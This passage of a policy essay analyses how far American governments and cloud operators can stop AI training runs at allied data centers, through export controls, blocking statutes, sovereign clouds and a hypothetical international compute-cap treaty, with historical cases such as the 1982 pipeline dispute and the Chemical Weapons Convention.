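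Washington had tried to prepare for this kind of defiance. According to a second Congressional Research Service briefing (1982), foreign buyers of American technology had signed contracts since the early 1950s promising to follow American rules when reselling it. Dresser claimed that its French subsidiary had made no promise to obey controls imposed later. BIS could require that promise in a chip license, but the promise would still be hard to enforce once the host government had forbidden the company to keep it.

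### A court replaces the managers

French courts had gone further in 1965, in a case that Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy* summarizes. The French truck maker Berliet ordered trailers from Fruehauf-France for export to China. Americans connected with Fruehauf Corporation of Detroit owned most of Fruehauf-France, and American trade with China was illegal. After American officials investigated, the Detroit company told its subsidiary to cancel the contract.

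The subsidiary's French directors went to court. The judges appointed a temporary administrator to run the company for three months and carry out the contract, and the appeals court in Paris upheld the appointment. The judges reasoned that canceling the contract would ruin the company and put more than 600 people out of work. The US Treasury then dropped the matter because the Detroit company no longer controlled the subsidiary.

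The court-appointed administrator let the Detroit parent truthfully say that it had tried to obey American law, and Berliet got its trailers. A host government today could likewise ask a court to put a hyperscaler's local subsidiary under an administrator, who would have legal control of the buildings and the staff's employment contracts. But unlike a trailer factory, which can make trailers without its parent's help, a cloud subsidiary may not have the passwords it needs to run its own machines.

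### Laws against obeying Washington

A government that doesn't want to seek a court order each time can pass a blocking statute, which forbids companies to obey certain foreign laws. In the pipeline dispute, Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980 to forbid four companies to comply with the American controls. One of them, John Brown Engineering, then shipped six of the turbines.

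The best-known blocking statute is the EU's Regulation 2271/96. The EU adopted it in 1996, after Congress passed sanctions that could punish foreign companies for doing business in Cuba, Iran and Libya. The regulation has four main parts:

- EU companies may not comply with the American laws listed in its annex, whether by acting or by deliberately failing to act.
- EU courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on those laws.
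- A company that loses money because of the listed laws can sue to recover it from whoever caused the loss.
- A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or the EU's.

The annex covers certain sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not American chip controls in general, so the regulation would have no effect on the imaginary campus until the Commission added the new American measure. When the Commission added renewed Iran sanctions in 2018, the change took about two months to come into force. A similar delay would outlast the tenant's 60-day training run, which has 30 days left.

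The regulation also applies to companies incorporated in the EU, which include a hyperscaler's Irish or German subsidiary but not its parent in Seattle. If the parent cuts off the tenant remotely, the subsidiary can plausibly say it did nothing.

National governments have seldom enforced the regulation. In 2007 Austria opened proceedings against the bank BAWAG, which had closed the accounts of about 100 Cubans before an American investor bought it. Austria dropped the case after the bank obtained an American exemption and restored the accounts. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, large European companies such as Total left Iran even though the regulation forbade them to comply with the sanctions. Germany's maximum fine was €500,000, and losing access to American banks would have cost these companies far more.

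Customers have had more success than governments. Telekom Deutschland canceled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank with a branch in Hamburg, soon after the sanctions returned. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a customer in this position can rely on the regulation directly. If the evidence suggests that the company acted to comply with American sanctions, it has to prove that it had another reason. A national court can cancel the termination, but it must consider whether the cost to the company would be disproportionate.

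An allied AI company could bring a similar case against its cloud provider if the host country had a suitable law. But that ruling came three years after Telekom's cancellation, so the company would also need a judge willing to issue an emergency order.

A host serious about resisting could pass a harsher law, with fines large enough to worry Microsoft, but it would probably hesitate if it hoped to attract more American data centers. Even a weak law might help a company that wants to resist, because the company can tell American officials that local law left it no choice. Dresser tried this defense in 1982, but the administration answered that the company had never tried to get out of the French order.

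### Who has the passwords?

A data center needs constant attention from the people who run its software, unlike a finished compressor, which keeps working after it leaves the factory. The host government and the operator therefore control different things that the tenant needs.

The host can seize the building, keep the electricity on, stop anyone from removing the chips, and order local staff to keep working. But the American operator controls the customer accounts, administrator passwords, software updates and the system that assigns work to machines. Other American companies control the supply of spare parts and new chips.

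The operator can use its control faster because it can disable the tenant's account from headquarters, without sending anyone to the campus. If the host then orders the local staff to restore the account, they may be willing but unable to do so.

The host's engineers could wipe the machines and install other software. The chips probably would not prevent this, since Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches. But the engineers would have to rebuild the systems that connect tens of thousands of chips and recover from failures, without help from the people who designed the site. They would also need the saved copies of the half-trained model. If those exist only on storage that the operator has locked, the tenant would have to restart training, so a tenant that expected trouble would keep its own copies elsewhere.

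The table gives rough estimates of how long different kinds of sites could run after an American order. They are inferences from how the sites work, because no host government has tried to keep a large AI data center running after such an order.

| Who runs the site | What the American company could still do | How long the host could keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler, partly from abroad | Cut off customers remotely | Perhaps hours, then weeks or months to rebuild |
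| Local partner using a hyperscaler's software | Stop updates and support | Probably months, with growing security problems |
| Local staff on a disconnected system | Refuse parts and future upgrades | Possibly years |
| Local operator with its own software | Refuse parts and new chips | Years, with fewer working chips over time |

Spare parts matter much less than one might think. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Faulty chips caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, and faulty chip memory caused another 72. Suppose that each of these 220 failures destroyed a chip, which is surely too pessimistic. At that rate, the tenant's 50,000 chips would suffer this many failures in its last 30 days:

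220 × (50,000 / 16,384) × (30 / 54) ≈ 373

That is less than 1 percent of the chips, so refusing to send replacements would barely slow the run, although at the same rate about a quarter of them would be lost over three years. If a local company operates the machines, the run will probably finish long before a shortage of parts affects it.

### What Microsoft switched off in 2025

Two episodes involving Microsoft have shaped the debate about whether allies can rely on American cloud companies. Only one began with an American order, though people often cite both as examples of American control.

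In February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and the US government applied them to the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. The sanctions barred Americans from providing services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Many Europeans concluded that the US government could disable an international institution on European soil.

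In a narrower statement, Microsoft said it had been in contact with the court since February, throughout the process that led to the disconnection of Khan, the sanctioned official, from its services. It also said it had never ceased or suspended services to the court itself. Microsoft did not say in the statement whether it or the court's own staff disconnected Khan.

The sanctions therefore required Microsoft to stop serving the prosecutor, not the whole court, and Microsoft says it did not cut off the court. That won't reassure an allied AI company much, because Washington could sanction a whole company as easily as it sanctioned a prosecutor. The EU could have added these sanctions to its blocking statute, as some members of the European Parliament asked, but it did not do so in 2025.

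The other episode began in August 2025, when The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, partly in the Netherlands. Microsoft reviewed its business records without reading the customer's files. On September 25 its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including the unit's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's subscriptions because its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

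Microsoft acted on its own contract, under pressure from employees and the press. No government had ordered it to, and Washington strongly supported Israel's military at the time. Microsoft continued to provide Israel with other services, including cybersecurity.

The Israeli case is better evidence of what an operator can do. Microsoft used billing and usage records to identify a forbidden use, then cut off part of a close American ally's military without visiting a data center or asking the Dutch government. But the announcement came seven weeks after the first report, and The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands in the meantime. A tenant with that much warning could also move its half-trained model if it could find 50,000 chips elsewhere.

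### Sovereign clouds

Before any dispute begins, host governments can also change who runs the machines. A sovereign cloud is designed to give the customer's country more control over its data or operations, though the term covers very different arrangements.

Stanford HAI sorts the hyperscalers' products into three tiers. In the first, the American company still owns and runs everything but adds technical protections. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so it can't read their data. These protections keep data private but do little to keep the machines running, because the company can still shut down machines whose data it can't read.

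Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to go to court against any order to suspend their European services. Stanford HAI sees such promises as an implicit admission that the technical protections don't remove American authority. A promise to sue is weaker than a promise to disobey, because unless a judge suspends the order, the company may have to comply while the case continues. Dresser's two failures in court suggest that a legal challenge might not succeed.

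In the second tier, a local company operates the cloud using American technology. France has two such companies. S3NS, which is majority-owned by the French defense group Thales, uses Google's cloud technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of French telecom and IT companies, uses Microsoft's. An American order to Google or Microsoft would not directly bind the French operator, which controls the customers' accounts, but the American company could still stop providing updates.

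The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon recently opened, is similar to the French arrangements in that EU residents run it and it is separate from Amazon's other systems. But Amazon owns all of it through German subsidiaries, so Stanford HAI considers it weaker legal protection. It resembles Dresser (France) in 1982, because the staff could obey the host government, in this case Germany's, and the US government could still punish the parent company.

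The third tier consists of systems disconnected from the company's global cloud, and sometimes from the internet. Defense and intelligence agencies use most of them. They should keep running longest after an order to the American company, though Stanford HAI notes doubts about how disconnected some of them are.

Stanford HAI concludes that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on American companies. It discloses funding from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Its conclusion does little to promote those funders, but its advice that governments accept some dependence on American suppliers is more favorable to them.

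Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) are more suspicious in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, comparing sovereign AI products with the concessions under which American and British companies produced oil in the Middle East in the twentieth century. The host was formally sovereign, but a foreign company controlled the resource inside its borders. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies came to take a resource that was already there, while AI companies offer to supply one. This difference also makes seizing a data center less useful than seizing an oil field, because the chips become outdated and the government has no assurance of getting new ones.

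### Europe builds its own

European governments are also supporting companies that don't depend on a hyperscaler's cloud. At a summit in Berlin in November 2025, participants announced more than €12 billion in investments and partnerships, according to SiliconANGLE's *What is sovereign AI* (2026). CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that President Emmanuel Macron called the same month for the EU to prefer European suppliers in public procurement.

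In 2026, at least 17 EU countries were preparing joint projects on AI and computing infrastructure, due to begin by early 2027, according to SiliconANGLE. From January 12, 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban cloud companies from charging customers to leave. This will make it cheaper to move from an American operator to a local one, but customers can move only if the local operator has enough chips.

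In a Gartner survey of 241 chief information officers in Western Europe, cited in a SiliconANGLE article, 61 percent said geopolitics would lead them to use more local providers. The survey measures intentions, and large organizations often take years to change cloud providers. The article's warnings about American suppliers also help its lead author sell his services, since he runs a firm that advises companies on sovereign AI.

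The French AI company Mistral has already borrowed $830 million from seven banks, none of them American, to equip a 44-megawatt data center outside Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips. By BIS's measure, those chips have roughly as much computing power as 47,000 H100s, close to what the tenant of the imaginary campus was using. Mistral could therefore attempt a training run of similar size within a few months, and there would be no American operator for Washington to order to stop it.

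The site still depends on American chips, as nearly all allied compute does. CSET concludes that the United States can stay closely tied to its allies' AI industries through chips, cloud services and models, even as the allies seek more autonomy.

This rearranges American control rather than removing it, but it also makes that control much slower. Washington could ask BIS to refuse Mistral's next shipment, which would matter a lot to a company that wants 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027. To stop a computing job on chips Mistral already has, American officials would probably have to ask the French government for help.

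## Would an international agreement on AI limits change the answer?

France has little reason to help stop a training run at Mistral today, because no rule forbids one. If France had signed an agreement limiting such runs, American officials could ask it to keep its promise. But a credible agreement would also have to bind the United States, which may be the hardest part to achieve.

### What one draft asks for

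People have been drafting such agreements for several years. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A stricter draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think artificial superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set limits on the number of operations that go into training a model:

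- Above 10^24 operations, training is banned.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer needs approval, and the authorities monitor the run.
- Below 10^22, the developer needs no permission.

People could keep using existing models, but developers could not train new ones with as much compute as many recent models used. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. The reporting threshold in President Biden's revoked order was 100 times the threshold for their ban. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that proposals for international agreements generally favor lower thresholds than existing laws and other prominent proposals do.

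To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the AI chips in their countries and track new ones from the factory. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second:

10^22 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

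10^24 / (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 160 million seconds, or 5 years

An unmonitored owner could therefore reach the lower threshold in under three weeks but would need years to reach the banned level. The tenant of the imaginary campus would reach the banned level in about 14 hours with its 50,000 H100s. No government could investigate and issue an order that quickly, so the operator would have to know whether the tenant has approval before a run starts.

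The draft's obligations fall on governments, which would have to impose them on data center operators. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips to check whether customers were training new models or running finished ones. They would also check that developers used only permitted training methods in the approved runs.

That last check is included because a fixed limit on operations becomes less strict over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations could do in four years what takes 81 × 10^24 today. They would therefore restrict research into better algorithms, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Miotti and Wasil have suggested that governments meet at least once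 a year to review the threshold.

The United States and China would lead the coalition and initially make up its executive council. Other countries matter because they could overtake the two leaders. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two paused together without enforcing the limit elsewhere, the next closest developer might need a couple of years to catch up. That developer could well be in an allied country.

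They admit that the political will for this agreement does not exist, but their draft shows how a treaty would change the legal position of an American operator abroad. Each member must prevent forbidden work "within their borders and jurisdictions". An American hyperscaler's data center in Norway is within Norway's borders, but the company is under American jurisdiction, so both governments would arguably have a duty to stop the same run. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, Washington and Paris gave Dresser's French subsidiary contradictory orders, whereas two governments that kept to the treaty would give consistent ones.

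### One cap, three data centers

The harder case is an ally that signs and then cheats. Suppose the United States, Norway, the UAE and South Korea agree to ban training runs above 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the draft. A local AI company in each of the three partner countries then starts a forbidden run on 10,000 H100s, with its government's quiet approval. Each run crosses the limit after about 29 days if the chips operate at 40 percent of peak speed.

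In Norway, an American hyperscaler owns and runs the site. Washington sends the order to the parent company, under a law Congress has passed to carry out the agreement. The order works because the hyperscaler assigns the chips and bills for them. It can see on the first day that a customer reserving 10,000 chips for two months could exceed the limit, and it can ask for proof of approval or refuse the reservation.

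The customer's best way around this is to split the run between two operators. It trains for two weeks on the hyperscaler's machines, copies the half-finished model, and continues on a Norwegian company's machines. Each operator sees about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the limit. Someone has to add the two counts together, and the obvious candidate is the Norwegian regulator, whose government wants the run to succeed. Norway could also order the hyperscaler to restore the service, though the company's local staff may be unable to do so without headquarters.

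In the UAE, an Emirati company owns the chips and employs the staff, while an American company supplies the cloud software and controls the customer accounts. The US government can order the American company to lock an account, but only the Emirati government can readily order the local company to stop the machines. The American order could be enough on its own, because rebuilding the system without the American partner might take longer than the run.

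But the American partner has to know about the run. If the contract gives the local company sole access to usage records, each partner can say that checking was the other's job. If the local company were G42, the government would also have a conflict of interest, because it would have to enforce the limit against a company that its own national security adviser chairs.

Washington has some leverage over future chips, because BIS could make compliance with a training limit a condition of renewing G42's license-free status in April 2027.

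In South Korea, a Korean company owns and runs everything except the design of the chips. The agreement gives Washington a claim against the South Korean government, which has to order the company to stop. Washington can also tell Nvidia to withhold new chips, but the Korean company already has enough to finish, so Seoul only needs to stall for a month. In 1975 and 1976, the United States needed about five months of open pressure to get South Korea to cancel a nuclear reprocessing plant that had not yet been built.

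Washington has more leverage over data centers that South Korea has yet to build. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large one there takes about 40 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States. BIS therefore has time to write the limit into export licenses before most of the chips arrive. Violating the limit could then make it illegal under American law for anyone to use or service the chips. A Korean company that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips would take that seriously, even if no American official could enter its data center.

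| Site | Who receives the order | What makes it effective | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, American hyperscaler | The American parent company | It can refuse or cut off the customer from headquarters | The customer splits the run with a local operator |
| UAE, shared control | The American partner, and the Emirati government for the local one | The American partner controls the accounts | Neither partner reports the run, or the government protects it |
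| South Korea, local operator | The South Korean government | The alliance and the need for future chips | The government stalls until the run ends |

The treaty would help Washington least in Norway, where an American law might be enough on its own. It would help more in South Korea, where American officials could object to a violation as a breach of the treaty and might also have inspectors who could prove it.

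China's membership would also matter, because a Korean company that lost access to Nvidia's chips might otherwise turn to Huawei, as Brazil turned to West Germany for nuclear technology. Under the draft, members would deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement, but this would rule out Huawei only as long as China complied.

### Virginia before Norway

Suppose the hyperscaler in Norway obeys the limit and turns the customer away. If the limit does not apply in the United States, the same hyperscaler can rent the customer 10,000 chips in Virginia, and the Norwegian engineers can log in from Oslo to train the same model. The data center in Norway loses a customer, but the hyperscaler keeps the business.

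Any Norwegian minister would find that arrangement hard to defend. French officials suspected in the 1970s that American nonproliferation policy was a way to win sales, and this arrangement would confirm the same suspicion about AI limits. Washington can legally impose stricter rules on its companies abroad than at home, but a limit that leaves out the country with about three-quarters of the world's AI compute would have little effect.

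An international agreement could bind every country equally, but it's unclear what equal limits would be. A freeze on each country's total compute would preserve the present distribution. Based on the shares in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), the United States would keep about 15 times as much compute as the European Union. European governments that are spending billions to catch up would probably reject that.

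A cap on the size of each training run sets the same limit for everyone. Most allied companies could not exceed a high cap anyway, so it would mainly restrain American companies, which train many of the largest models. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the downsides of their plan. Allies would therefore accept this version most easily, but Washington would have the most trouble persuading American companies, which it needs as enforcers, to support it.

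Unequal agreements can work. Most American allies accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let only five countries keep nuclear weapons, partly because they had American protection. But Norway and Japan did not have to give up an export industry when they agreed not to build nuclear weapons. An ally that gave up large AI models while American companies kept selling them would expect something in return, perhaps guaranteed access to the best American models.

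It also matters whether domestic or international limits come first. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had outlined a plan that put international coordination before serious domestic regulation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group says it may be good to start with domestic rules. Its concern is the risk from AI rather than relations with Norway, but an American limit already in force would also be the best answer to an ally that suspects a trick.

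That limit would probably need a new statute, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act is a poor fit for a purely domestic training run. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog adds that the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorize peacetime tariffs. The case was about tariffs, but a hyperscaler's lawyers could use it to argue that the act does not authorize training limits either.

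The president does not want such a limit either. After Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development in September 2026, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Washington therefore cannot currently make a credible request that an ally accept a limit it refuses for itself.

If Congress did pass such a law, enforcing it at American-run sites abroad would become much easier. To comply in Virginia, the hyperscalers would have to build systems that check reservations and stop forbidden runs, and they could probably use much the same systems in Norway. They would also have less reason to resist there, since they would already have lost the larger fight at home.

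### What chemical makers accepted and drug makers refused

Whether they would lose that fight depends partly on what AI companies want. American industries responded very differently to international inspection under two earlier treaties.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans countries from making, keeping or using chemical weapons. It also covers private industry, because ordinary factories handle many of the ingredients. Companies must declare certain chemicals they make or use above set quantities, and international inspectors visit their plants. A member country can also demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another.

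American chemical makers supported all this. Their trade group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, advised the negotiators for years, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. The association then urged the Senate to approve the treaty, and the Senate did so in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

The companies had commercial reasons to support the convention. It restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined, and the association warned that its members could lose as much as $600 million in sales a year if the United States stayed out. The ban itself had little effect on their business, which was in plastics, pesticides and solvents, and no respectable company wanted to be known for supplying poison gas.

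Even so, Congress allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and prohibited inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have added one, with declarations and visits to facilities, including commercial laboratories and drug plants. The main American drug makers' association would accept investigations when there was specific evidence of a violation but opposed routine visits. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft protocol.

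The drug makers' opposition was only one reason. The administration also argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put American biodefense secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. It was skeptical of several other arms control agreements too. The industry's opposition gave a reluctant government another argument and left the protocol's supporters without the kind of business ally they had had in 1997.

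The technology explains some of the difference between the two industries. A chemical arsenal takes tons of material, so an inspector can learn a lot by comparing what enters a plant with what leaves it. A biological weapon can begin with a small vial, and equipment that makes a vaccine can also grow a pathogen. To judge what a drug plant is doing, an inspector may have to examine its microbial strains and production methods, which are the secrets the company most wants to keep.

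The incentives also differed, because chemical makers had to weigh inspections against lost exports. The biological protocol threatened no comparable loss of trade, so drug makers saw mainly the drawbacks of letting outsiders in.

### What AI companies said in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to try to coordinate with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and OpenAI promised to give evaluators access too.

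Anthropic has already given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, office space, company computers and access to internal systems, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. Like the trial inspections at chemical plants, this arrangement gives both sides practice before any law requires such access.

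Amodei also wants a law, and in November he proposed letting regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Under his proposal, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

OpenAI's framework from June was weaker. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the framework would require a government evaluation before a model's release, but the evaluator could not block the model, and the company could release it if the evaluation ran late.

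Even Amodei is not asking for a cap like the one in the three examples. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers not to cap compute but to block models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He gave no values for those levels.

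Amodei's argument for limiting capability rather than compute is reasonable, because improving algorithms make compute a worse measure of danger every year. But a capability limit needs more intrusive inspection. A cap on compute is the chemical kind of rule, since an inspector can do most of the checking by counting chips and hours. A limit on capability is closer to the biological kind, because the inspector has to test the model itself and trust that the company has not hidden what the model can do.

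Like drug makers, the AI companies also limit what they are willing to disclose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company shows compute and training information to evaluators instead of publishing it because it is commercially sensitive. Redactions can cover some details of how its models are built. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks that the AI companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, in order to protect their intellectual property.

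METR is also an American organization that Anthropic chose. Under a treaty led by the United States and China, some of the inspectors might be Chinese, and they would want the compute records. The Chemical Weapons Convention handled a similar fear with strict rules on confidential information. An AI company would have more to lose, because a thief could copy a finished model but not a chemical plant.

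Some critics doubt that the companies' statements are worth much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors commercially and preparing to go public when it proposed slowing down. A leading company may well favor rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

Anthropic has since postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, and is testing a 14-day version of the waiting period. But 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require, and Diario TI reports that he presents the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

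IFP, a think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the American government to prepare to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP wants the United States to work with China on verification, and wants countries with national AI institutes to develop the technical means for it together. Allied governments could take part in that work before anyone agrees on a limit.

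AI companies now look more like the chemical makers in their attitude to inspections, with some of the drug makers' worries about secrets. They differ from both on the limit itself, because chemical and drug makers did not sell the weapons that the treaties banned, whereas training larger models is central to an AI company's business. A low cap such as 10^24 operations would stop that work, and the companies' support for evaluators gives little reason to think they would accept it. They might accept a much higher cap, especially if it also bound their rivals in China and Europe.

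Most of these statements also come from companies that develop models, while the order in Norway would go to a company that rents out machines. Google does both, and the head of its AI laboratory endorsed Amodei's proposal. An evaluator in Anthropic's offices costs nothing to an operator that mainly sells computing, but a cap on its customers' training runs would leave it with unused chips to rent out.
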